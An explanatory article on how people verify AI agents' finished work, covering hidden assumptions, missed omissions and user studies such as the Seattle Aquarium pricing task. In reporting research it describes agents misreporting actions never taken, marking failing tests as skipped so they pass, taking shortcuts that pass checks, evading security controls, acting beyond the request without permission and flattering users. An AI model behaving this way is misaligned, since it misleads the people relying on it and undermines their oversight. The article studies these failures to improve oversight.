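# How people check the work of AI agents: hidden assumptions, changing standards and accounts of the process

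## What is there to check when an agent finishes a task?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. A chatbot answers a question in text, while an agent given the same question may open a browser, visit several sites, run a short program on what it found and save the output as a file. People use agents to repair software, write reports that draw on hundreds of web pages, compare prices, shop and make bookings. An agent that clicks, types and reads the screen in a browser or on a desktop is called a computer-use agent. When an agent of any kind finishes, someone has to decide whether the work is right. This is usually the person who asked for it, and they may have been doing something else while the agent ran.

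A present-day agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text and images. The agent runs this model in a loop. At each turn, the model receives the goal, a history of the run so far and an observation, such as a screenshot of the current web page. It writes some reasoning and names an action, such as clicking, scrolling down or running code. Conventional software performs the action, and the changed page becomes the next observation.

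For most tasks, the agent itself decides when to stop. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, tested a research agent built at Microsoft on tasks with and without a clear sign of success. One set consisted of small web puzzles that display a password on completion, and the agent kept making new plans if it didn't have the password. Another set consisted of general research questions, where nothing on the screen marked success and the agent had to judge for itself when it was done. Most ordinary requests resemble the research questions, so an agent's message that it has finished is another output of the model that did the work.

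### What the agent leaves behind

The most visible thing to check is the result, such as a figure, a report or a piece of code. The agent may also have taken actions with other effects, such as adding items to a shopping cart, creating a file or booking a restaurant in the user's name. These actions can go beyond the request. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card, because the card brings a better deal. A user who checks only the flight would miss the credit card.

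The user can also check the trace, a readable record of what the agent planned, did and saw. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) use the word for everything a system displays about its progress, including the planned steps, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries, citations and screenshots. Some parts of a trace are more reliable than others. The model writes the descriptions, and their faithfulness, or how well they match what the agent did and why, can vary. Screenshots depend less on the model's wording, but they can be incomplete. While preparing material for one of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues retook by hand any screenshot that the software had captured before the page loaded, or that did not reach far enough down the page to show the text the agent had cited.

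Researchers often divide what there is to check into the outcome, which is the result the agent delivers, and the process, which is the steps and sources it used to get there. A person can follow the process live or examine everything after the run has ended, which is called post-hoc verification. Many users want to check afterwards. One participant told Mozannar and colleagues that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose," and eight of the twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review.

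### Four questions about finished work

Someone checking a finished task can ask whether the agent understood the goal, chose a suitable plan, carried out the steps, and produced a result that meets the user's criteria. People tend to treat these as one question, since a mistake in understanding usually spoils everything after it. But an agent can fail at any one of them alone. A small example is a request to find the fare for the cheapest direct train to Leeds on Friday.

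- **Understanding.** The user means tomorrow, and the agent searches for Friday of next week. Its plan is sensible and it runs the search properly. The same train happens to be the cheapest in both weeks, at the same fare, so the answer is right anyway.
- **Plan.** The agent has the correct Friday but plans to take the fare from a reseller that does not always list every train. It follows this plan exactly, and on this occasion the reseller's list is complete.
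- **Steps.** The plan includes ticking a filter for direct trains. The agent never ticks it, although the trace shows the step as done. The cheapest train turns out to be direct.
- **Result.** The agent reads the request correctly, plans well and does everything it planned. The train leaves at ten past five in the morning. The user would never take it and had not thought to mention that.

In the first three cases, the answer was right only by luck. A correct fare is enough for a user who needs it once, but not for one who plans to send the agent on the same errand every week, because the reseller's list will be incomplete sooner or later. Repeat use is normal, and the Microsoft agent can turn a completed run into a saved plan for later requests, even if the run worked by luck. The early train shows that the result needs checking too, since a user who reviewed only the process would have approved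 it.

The example also shows why the question about the result is the hardest to make precise. "Direct", "Friday" and "cheapest" are requirements, conditions that the request states or implies and that the result must meet. A person can list them before the run starts and check them afterwards. The user's correctness criteria are wider and include everything the user would expect of the result, such as a reasonable departure time, even if nobody wrote it down. A task is underspecified when the request leaves open a point that the right answer depends on. The agent has to settle that point to finish, and if it does so without the user having decided, it makes an assumption, in this case that any departure time would do. Criteria can also change once a person sees results, which is called criteria drift. Accepting wrong output, for whatever reason, is called overreliance.

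Bansal and colleagues describe an agent sent to fix a bug in a shared code repository. The agent might miss the requirement that the fix work with older versions of the software, or plan a change to the source code but forget the related tests. Its fix might remove the bug but open a security hole or delete an unrelated function. The paper also lists a fix so convoluted that, even if the code is correct, the user spends longer reviewing it than they should have to.

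### Verification as a problem of communication

Bansal and colleagues describe verification as a basic problem of communication between people and agents. They draw on the psychology of conversation, which holds that two people who talk need common ground, meaning knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and take each other to share. People build common ground in small exchanges, in which one person presents something and the other shows that they have understood, often just by nodding. The psychologist Susan Brennan applied this idea to computers, arguing that users need evidence that the machine has registered what they meant, and that they have to do laborious checks to get it when the interface gives poor feedback.

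This becomes harder with agents, because a request is short and the work that follows is long. Bansal and colleagues list twelve challenges. Three concern how the user conveys the goal, the preferences to respect and what the agent should do differently next time. Five concern how the agent conveys what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, what side effects it caused and whether it achieved the goal. The other four apply to every exchange, and the first of these is helping the user verify the agent's behaviour. It belongs there because stating a goal clearly achieves little if the agent misreads it and the user has no way to find out. Users need to check whether the agent understood the request and whether they themselves understand what it did.

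Some of what a user needs to check isn't visible in the finished result. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that delivers a 100-page literature survey in which a certain author does not appear. Perhaps the author wrote nothing relevant, or the agent never searched the place where the papers are. The survey reads the same either way, so the user can only find out by checking how the agent did the search. More information doesn't simply solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the right level of detail, which Bansal and colleagues also list as a challenge. In another of their scenarios, an agent that manages social media accounts sends so many updates that its user overlooks the important one, about a post moved to an unfortunate date.

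The twelve challenges come from experience building agents and from earlier literature, and most of the examples are invented. The challenges identify where communication can break down but don't measure how often it does. In one of the few real examples, ChatGPT was asked to chart the features of a public dataset about leaves and returned a chart of simulated data, because the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user could not have told from the chart alone that the data was simulated.

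The amount of work behind each request has grown a great deal since 2024. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks, largely in software. A single request can therefore produce what would take a person more than three working days, but about half the attempts at that length fail. METR's testers can tell which ones failed because the tasks have answers they can check, while the ordinary user has no answer key. Employers cannot yet skip checking even the best models' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*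 (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Magentic-UI and the aquarium request

Much of the detailed evidence on how people check a computer-use agent comes from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that Mozannar and colleagues built to study how people and agents work together. It is a useful example because it has most of the inspection features that commercial products offer.

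The user starts a session by typing a request. If the request seems unclear, the system asks a question. Otherwise it drafts a plan, a short list of steps in plain English. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept the current one, and nothing runs until the user accepts. A coordinating model, the Orchestrator, then hands each step to a specialised agent: one drives a browser, one writes and runs code, and one handles files. The Orchestrator can also ask the user for help, as another member of the team. The designers instructed it to try the other agents first because they wanted to interrupt people as little as possible.

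While the agent works, one half of the window shows the steps as text and the other half shows the live browser. The user can pause the run, take over the mouse, change something and hand control back. Each completed step collapses into a summary, which the user can expand to see the individual actions, and an icon beside an action links to the matching screenshot. At the end, the user gets a final answer and any files, and can review the steps or ask follow-up questions in the chat.

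The system asks the user to approve consequential actions. Its developers labeled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls without asking. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a separate language model judges whether to ask. These approvals guard against harm but do much less to prevent errors. Copying the wrong price from a web page counts as harmless and reversible, so an agent that only gathers information can make mistakes throughout a task without ever asking for approval.

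Two facts affect how far the system's results generalize. The people who built it also ran the main studies of how users check it. Saleema Amershi, Adam Fourney and Hussein Mozannar co-wrote all three Microsoft papers named here. Its models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The 2025 tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, and with o4-mini the system answered about 43% of the general research questions correctly, compared with 92% for people. Current agents make fewer mistakes of the kind it made, but what people overlook when they read a trace probably depends less on the model's age.

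In one request that recurs through this research, a user wants to know how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and expects to visit four times in a year. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave this request to twelve people, along with an order for a pizza and a search for tuna recipes. An agent has to look up the prices of passes and tickets, then multiply, add and subtract. The user gets back a dollar amount and has to decide whether to believe it.

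## Which of an agent's mistakes do people miss?

People usually notice when an agent's work visibly breaks, but often miss mistakes when the result looks complete. Most of the evidence comes from small studies of people who work in technology. One of the most detailed is the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which included the aquarium request.

### Three requests at once

The twelve participants worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. Each session lasted an hour. After a demonstration and a practice run, participants started three tasks at the same time, because the researchers wanted to see how people check an agent while doing something else. In the first task, the agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to a shopping cart. In the second, it had to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and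 save their names and links to a file in alphabetical order. The third was the aquarium calculation. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and they could edit the agent's plan or try again.

The researchers then checked the final results by hand, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. The pizza order was wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium figure in ten of twelve. These counts are lenient because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. Only one recipe list was fully correct. Three others fell short of "all the appetizers" but were reasonable, and one participant noticed that a recipe was missing and decided that five out of six was good enough.

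A person can notice an agent's error and still end up with a wrong final result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The counts therefore measure how well the person and the agent did together. The closest figure to a detection rate is three out of six for the estimated price, which is far too small a sample to generalize from.

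The three tasks also differ in how easily people can see an error in the result. A shopping cart shows its contents on one screen. In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and believed a log entry showing three added items when the cart held two. Looking at the cart would have revealed the mistake. A recipe list can be correct on every line and still lack a recipe, and a dollar amount that is off by the price of a few tickets looks as believable as the correct one. This probably explains part of the difference in error counts, but the aquarium task was also harder for the agent, and the study can't separate the two effects.

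### What people look at when they check

Four of the twelve participants concentrated on the final result and paid little attention to the trace. Another four looked for errors only when something in the result seemed unlikely. This saves a lot of time but misses wrong results that look plausible. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), a study of newcomers to agents, describes one person who became suspicious when an agent offered a rental car for $10 a day. An incorrect price of $45 would not have made that person suspicious.

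Three participants in the Magentic-UI study had doubts about how the agent was working and chose not to look into them. During the aquarium task, one saw that the agent was not on the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point," and decided to trust it anyway. A clearer display would not have helped this participant much, because they had already found the weak point in the work but were unwilling to spend more time on it.

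Traces take a long time to read. Nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, screenshots and plans were too long or repetitive, or did not divide into meaningful steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example from Magentic-One, an earlier Microsoft system in which five agents work together. A user asked which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to name two cities. Reading them takes about half an hour, which may be longer than looking up the answer.

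Checking an agent's run is harder after time away from it. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that if they missed a point or didn't check immediately, it was hard to go back. Someone who returns after twenty minutes has to work out from a list of clicks why the agent opened a certain page, which they would have known if they had watched the run.

People outside technology firms have these habits too. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people with varied occupations use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or budget $2,000 for personal development. None of them had used an agent before. Some ignored pages of logs and judged only the finished product. Others wanted to follow the work but struggled to pick out the important moments, because the text was all formatted the same way and went past too quickly. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one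 operational error, and many Operator users didn't realise anything had gone wrong, because it generally froze without an error message.

People who do examine the details tend to choose the ones that are easy to check. In a later study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, with twelve new participants and a newer model, nine participants checked things like the arithmetic and four checked whether the screenshots matched the text, often while missing an error in another part of the work. Arithmetic is easy for people to check because all the figures are already in front of them, but in the aquarium task the sum can be correct even when one of the ticket prices is an estimate. Similarly, matching a screenshot to the text confirms that the agent saw what it reported, but the agent may have been looking at the wrong page.

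### Errors of omission

An error of omission is something the agent failed to do or look at. For example, in most of the wrong attempts at the tuna recipe task, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. It returned a file of real recipes with working links, so a participant could open every link, confirm that each dish contained tuna, and still not know that the list was incomplete.

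Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A person can test a statement by comparing it with its source, which the trace often links to. To find an omission, they have to know from somewhere else what the agent should have found, because the trace lists only the pages the agent opened. In the literature survey that Bansal and colleagues imagined, for example, the trace wouldn't show that an author was missing. Users can catch such omissions only if they already know what should be there or repeat part of the search, which is the work they wanted to hand over.

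Users are aware of this. In the later study, all twelve participants felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough, and four thought they would still need a search engine to check whether anything was missing. One said they were trusting the model to search completely, "but I can't really check that," and could check only whether certain facts were right or wrong.

An agent can also skip a step in a calculation and still get an acceptable answer. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The lab's rule is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, which preserves the differences between individuals. The agent used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's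 speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. With a less typical fly, the same procedure would have given a wrong result, and the file would have looked just as tidy.

### Mistakes that give no signal

The studies so far suggest that people depend on visible signs of trouble. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* by giving 36 participants Python programming tasks and a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code either was correct, contained a plausible defect that passed the automatic checks, or contained a defect that made those checks fail. Every participant worked under all three conditions while the researchers recorded their clicks,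 eye movements and heart activity.

Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed. They often missed silent defects, and many of those who missed them were highly confident. They did review the code, but some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect. For example, running a program once on ordinary input does not show how it handles an empty file. Others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

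Clicks, scrolls and follow-up messages may not show how carefully people supervise agents. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes," "no," or a request to fix whatever hadn't worked.

Silent defects also occur outside programming tests. A researcher in the fruit fly lab described how an agent can shift data by one video frame when moving it between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The code runs without errors and the graph looks reasonable, but every label is attached to the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

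### The failures people report and the ones they forget

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied a much wider range of failures. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures in total, and sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups. The researchers checked a sample against their own labels and found that the model's labels were nearly always right, but that it had found only about two-thirds of the failures.

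Here, a failure means that the agent handled the work in a way the user did not expect. The researchers excluded cases where the agent just wasn't capable enough, such as when it couldn't solve a coding problem.

| Group | Typical case | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent keeps running without making progress, or stops too early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | It ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan | 26.8% |
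| Misrepresentation | It reports actions that it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | It changes things outside the task, or takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It sounds more certain than it should, or flatters the user | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | It reveals data to people or tools that should not have them | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimization | It passes a check without doing what the check was for | 1.9% |

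The shares measure how often people post about each kind of failure, not how often it happens. People can't post about failures they never noticed, and they are more likely to post about frustrating ones. Coding communities were also among the largest and most active.

The researchers then surveyed 73 people who use agents frequently. Each person read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Failures rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, Spearman's rho between the two ratings was -0.61. Rho is 1 when two rankings match exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. The failures that people rated as both serious and hard to notice included getting around a security control, taking a consequential step without permission and reporting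 work that the agent had not done.

The survey recorded people's perceptions and did not measure whether they would catch such a failure. In 178 of the 365 ratings, the person had never experienced the failure they were rating. People may also consider a failure more serious because it is hidden, in which case the two ratings partly express the same judgment. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is better evidence that people miss silent errors. The survey adds a reason to worry that the missed errors include harmful ones, since users don't expect the most harmful errors to be the easiest to see.

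People's reports of past experience may also miss mistakes they never saw. Five of the 17 people who rated the security failure said they had experienced it, compared with 13 of the 16 who rated excessive flattery. Users see flattery in the agent's replies, but an agent can disable a safety control in a part of the system they never open. The security failure may therefore be rare, or people may not find out about it.

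People also forget many of the failures they did notice. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked each participant to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind being studied, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned flattery. How often people mentioned a category was almost unrelated to how many later recognised it from a scenario (rho -0.06). A company that simply asks its users what goes wrong will therefore get an incomplete list, even of the errors they noticed.

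### How software developers check

Software developers should be better able than most users to catch an agent's mistakes, because they have automatic tests, tools that show exactly which lines have changed, and practice in reviewing other people's code. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for their work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

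The developers supervised their agents in four ways. Before giving the agent a task, they set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then planned the work with it, often dividing a large job into pieces small enough to test separately. While the agent ran, they could watch its actions and step in, although they rarely did. Afterwards they reviewed the code, tested it and asked for corrections. The researchers suspect that so few people watched because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and the developer could go straight to the result.

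Even experienced programmers found the review at the end difficult. One said that their understanding of code they hadn't written was "very surface level," and that changing a font size had taken them a long time. When developers asked the agent to fix one problem, it might change other parts of the code too, so they felt they had to review everything again.

Some people took the shortcut of judging the work by the agent's plan and assuming that the agent had followed it. This is risky, because departures from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan, made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit. Others treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are easier to review than code, as one developer explained, but several pointed out that relying on them works only if the tests are good. When one Reddit user asked an agent to make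 some failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also passed the experiment's automatic checks.

Many developers also skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when working with unfamiliar technology. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit." This may be the most worrying shortcut, because people rely on it when they are least able to recognise a mistake.

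Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, especially since the developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. But code with a defect that a shortcut can't detect will pass the check just as sound code does.

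Interviews depend on what people say they do. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to work on 33 real problems in software projects they had already contributed to. Unlike the developers in the interviews, these developers followed the agent live for 84% of their requests, and for 23% of requests they made no other check. When the agent changed code, they examined the changes 67% of the time and read its explanation 31% of the time.

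The difference in live watching probably has more to do with the setting than with the people. The Cursor sessions encouraged people to watch, because a researcher was present, participants worked on one task at a time, and only three of the 19 had used Cursor before. The interviews are probably closer to what happens in ordinary work, when other tasks are waiting. Even in the sessions, the three experienced users read explanations after 18% of code changes, compared with 35% for the newcomers.

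Long replies also made information easy to miss. One developer asked for a link to some documentation, overlooked it in the agent's wordy answer and searched the web for it instead. Missing a link like this wastes a few minutes, but the developer could have missed a warning in the same paragraph just as easily.

### Which findings are likely to last

The agents' failure rates in these studies are out of date. Kumar and colleagues found that developers solved 38% of the problems they handed over whole and 83% of those they worked through step by step, but the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Current models often complete much longer tasks in one go. In the Reddit posts, failures to follow instructions and plans also fell, from 31% of reported instances to 21% in about eighteen months, while complaints about agents that waste resources or keep running without progress became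 more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that people have responded by giving them bigger jobs.

The people doing the checking have changed much less, so Kumar and colleagues expect their findings to stay relevant. This is more convincing for some findings than for others. Newcomers will learn what "clicking element" means in a log, and designers can shorten the log or add an error message when an agent freezes. Omissions are a more lasting problem. A more capable agent will probably overlook fewer things, but a list of what it did still won't include what it overlooked. People also have limited time to read logs, which matters more as agents take on longer tasks.

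People may become worse at catching errors as agents improve. Passi and Singh argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent. Research on older kinds of automation found the same tendency. If an agent makes a mistake in one task out of a hundred, a careful person will usually check dozens of correct results before finding anything wrong. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked the agent's work at first but stopped once the agent seemed to be doing a good job. Users could still be better off overall, because if the agent makes far fewer errors, fewer may slip through even when people catch a smaller share of them.

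None of these studies followed the same people for months while their agents improved, so the size of this effect is unknown. Some evidence suggests that a visible failure makes people attentive again. Another interviewee had become careless until an AI cited an article that didn't exist. They said this "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. The interviews don't show how long that renewed care lasts.

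## What does an agent assume without telling the user?

An agent can give a wrong answer without making a mistake that a careful reader could find. It opens a suitable page and gets the sum right, but the answer depends on an assumption about something the user left open. In the aquarium request, the user doesn't say where the family lives or which days they plan to visit. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, and its prices vary by day. The agent may also fail to find a price for the five-year-old. It has to choose how to handle each of these gaps before it can give a dollar amount.

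Few people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed the agent's assumptions. Three noticed that the child's price was an estimate, and three noticed that prices varied by day. Only two noticed that the agent had treated the family as living outside Washington State. One got a question about it from Magentic-UI, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Because the study counted answers leniently, an answer could count as correct and still be wrong for a family from Seattle.

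### Five kinds of assumption

Assumptions differ in what the agent lacks, and this affects who could supply it.

Sometimes the agent has to choose a meaning for the request. "Daily tickets" could mean several things on a site where the price changes from day to day. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. All three are sensible, and the agent could not find out by browsing which one a particular user wants.

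The agent may also need a fact about the user. The clearest example is whether the family lives in Washington. In another task from the same research, the agent had to compare shipping prices, which depend on whether the parcel is going to a home or a business. The user knows both answers and could give either in a word.

An estimated value, such as the child's ticket price, is different because the user doesn't know it either. If the agent asked, the user would have to check the aquarium's website, which is the agent's job. The danger comes when the agent adds the estimate to prices it did look up.

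An agent also makes assumptions when it chooses its sources. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people judge finished runs. Five were uneasy about facts that the agent had taken from AI-generated summaries on search pages, and six about facts taken from the titles of search results. One pointed out that a user can follow the agent's path through its own citations but "cannot validate by other sources." When an agent relies on one site, it assumes that other sites would agree with that one or matter less.

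Finally, when the agent decides to stop searching, it assumes that nothing it hasn't seen would change the answer. It did this in the recipe task when it left part of the appetizer section unread. One assumption can lead to another, as in the aquarium runs, where the agent gave up looking for the child's price and then made one up.

### How far the aquarium answer can move

A calculation with invented prices shows how much such choices can matter. Suppose the family's annual passes cost $250 in total, an adult ticket costs *a* dollars, a ticket for the older child costs *c* dollars, and the two-year-old gets in free. Without passes, four visits with two adults would cost 4 × (2*a* + *c*) dollars, so the passes would save 4 × (2*a* + *c*) − 250 dollars.

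| Invented prices | Adult | Older child | Four visits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $35 | $25 | $380 | $130 |
| Washington residents | $28 | $20 | $304 | $54 |
| Peak days | $42 | $30 | $456 | $206 |

The largest saving is nearly four times the smallest, even though the arithmetic is correct in every row and each figure would match a screenshot of the price list. Estimating a price can also change the answer. Each dollar of error in the child's ticket changes the saving by four dollars, so an agent that guessed $20 instead of the standard $25 would report $110 instead of $130. An error in the adult price changes the saving by twice as much, because there are two adults.

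Whether the choice of prices matters depends on how the family uses the answer. With four visits, the passes save money at all three sets of prices, so a family that only wants to know whether to buy them gets the right advice. If a child falls ill and the family makes only three visits, the passes save $35 at standard prices and $92 at peak prices, but lose $22 at resident prices. The agent can't tell from the request alone how firm the plan for four visits is, or whether the user wants a yes or no or an exact figure for a budget, so it can't judge how much a wrong guess would matter.

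### Where the defaults come from

The best evidence on where these defaults come from is a comparison of two museum websites. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user was a Washington resident on the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page. It consistently assumed the opposite on the Seattle Aquarium site, which makes visitors tick a box to claim residency. Nothing about the user had changed between the two tasks, so the agent can hardly have based its assumptions on the user.

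The agent may take the easiest path through a website. This fits the aquarium well, because ticking the box takes an extra action. It fits the Children's Museum less well. If all the prices are on one page, the resident price is no easier to read than the other, so something else must have affected the choice, perhaps the order on the page. Two websites are also very little evidence. A direct test would be to give the same agent two copies of a ticket page that differ only in whether the residency box starts out ticked.

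Benchmarks, the tests that researchers use to compare agents, contain similar defaults. Each is a set of tasks with an answer key that usually credits only one answer per task. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' examples, when several answers were reasonable, the official one was the easiest to reach. The official answer to the shipping task, which comes from the benchmark AssistantBench, assumes that the parcel isn't going to a home. An agent that considered the more common case of home delivery would have to tick a box to get that price, and would then be marked wrong. Many benchmarks also give the agent nobody to ask. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Computer Agent Arena* that earlier tests treat computer-use agents as fully autonomous.

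This plausibly shapes the agents, though that is conjecture. Developers want good benchmark scores, and they also train models on tasks with answers that software can check. If the reward depends only on the final answer and no user is present, an agent gets nothing for asking a question but full marks for a lucky guess, so this training would favour guessing. Models may also fall back on whatever is most common in the text they learned from. One participant in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the agent had had to choose a breed of dog and "chose the most common." A single remark is a hint at most, and none of these studies compared agents with different training.

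An agent's default may change from one run to the next. Bansal and colleagues point out that an agent can take different actions on the same request because the websites it visits change, even if its model's output doesn't vary at random. If an aquarium redesigned its ticket page, for example, the agent could start to assume that a visiting family are residents. Someone who sends the agent on the same errand every month would see only that the saving had gone down.

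### Settling points in the plan

One remedy is to settle open questions before the agent starts work. Seven of the twelve participants in the first study used Magentic-UI's planning stage to add their preferences. Corrections at this stage take little effort because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

Planning together also seems likely to teach people when to trust the agent, because they have seen what it intends to do. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied how involved people were in each stage. They looked at how well the tasks turned out and whether people's trust was calibrated, meaning they trusted the agent when it was right and doubted it when it was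 wrong.

Involvement improved the results in some ways, as people fixed poor plans and caught errors during execution. But it didn't calibrate their trust in the outcome, and He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans looked plausible. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. On some tasks, their changes made the plan worse.

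The aquarium request shows how a plausible plan can mislead. A good plan would be to look up the price of the passes and the price of daily tickets, multiply the ticket price by four and subtract. It can give $130, $54 or $206, depending on choices the plan leaves out. A user could read and agree with every step and be no better able to judge the answer.

Many open points can't appear in a plan because the agent finds them only when it reaches the page. For example, a user who hasn't visited the aquarium's website wouldn't expect a residency box. The agent may then revise its plan, and three participants in the first study wanted to see more clearly what had changed. Planning therefore works best for things the user already knows they care about, such as a budget or a preferred website.

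### Asking during the run

An agent can also stop and ask when a request leaves something open. Half the participants in the first study wanted more questions than Magentic-UI asked. One, who had asked it for restaurant recommendations, wanted "really basic ones," such as what the budget was and whether they were vegan. Two wanted the agent to collect its questions and ask them all at once. Four wanted to propose an alternative when Magentic-UI asked them to approve an action, but they could only accept or refuse.

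In a larger study by Wang and colleagues, 1,058 people wrote their own tasks, watched two unnamed agents attempt each one on identical virtual computers, and voted for the agent they preferred. The requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was. Agents could ask the user for input during a run. Across 2,201 votes and 12 agents, those that asked once or twice won more often than those that never asked or asked many times.

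This is a correlation, and the questions may not have won the votes. Claude Sonnet 4, which ranked highest of the twelve agents, was also one of two that Wang and colleagues single out for using questions well, but voters may have preferred it because it finished more tasks correctly. An agent that calls on the user four times may be doing so because the run is already going badly. Separating these effects would require running the same agent on the same tasks with and without questions. The votes still suggest that people don't mind an occasional interruption.

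Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* the harm from a wrong guess and *c* the harm from interrupting the user. Guessing does *p* × *L* harm on average, so a question is worth asking when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. This idea is older than current agents. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier research on dialogue systems that chose their next action by weighing their uncertainty about the user's goal against the harms and benefits of each option.

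Again with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that the family in the residency question lives in Washington, and that after a wrong guess the user would need 15 minutes to discover the mistake, run the task again and reread the result. If the agent guesses that the family lives elsewhere, the user loses 4.5 minutes on average. If the user is at the screen and can answer in one minute, the agent should ask. With these times, a question is worth asking whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one in fifteen, or about 7%.

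Now suppose the agent also estimates a 3% chance that the family wants passes that admit a guest. Guessing wastes 27 seconds on average, which doesn't justify a one-minute interruption. But if the agent is already going to ask about residency, adding the second question might take only ten more seconds, so it is worth including. This time saving is a good argument for bundling questions, as two participants wanted.

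The rule is only as good as the estimates used in it. An interruption takes a minute if the user is at the screen, but if they are in a meeting, the agent may sit idle for an hour. People also differ in how much they want to be involved. Shome and colleagues found that Operator and Manus didn't adapt to these differences, one of five barriers they list for newcomers. The harm from a wrong guess is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the user will do with the answer and whether they would notice the error.

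The rule also depends on the agent acting correctly on the reply. The two participants who discovered the residency assumption both asked for resident prices, and Magentic-UI gave them to neither. If an agent acts correctly on the reply only half the time, the residency question saves 2.25 minutes instead of 4.5, and if it can't operate the tick box at all, the question only wastes the user's time.

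Even an agent that judged all this well would have to make some decisions without asking the user. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every decision, such as whether each source is trustworthy, would overburden the user.

### Listing assumptions afterwards

For those decisions, the agent can take the default and disclose it with the result. Neither the agent nor the user has to wait for the other, and the user can review all the assumptions together when they come back. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the agent's assumptions alongside the task's requirements. In their second study, half the participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. In the third, three participants disagreed with a listed assumption and would have changed it if the task had been their own.

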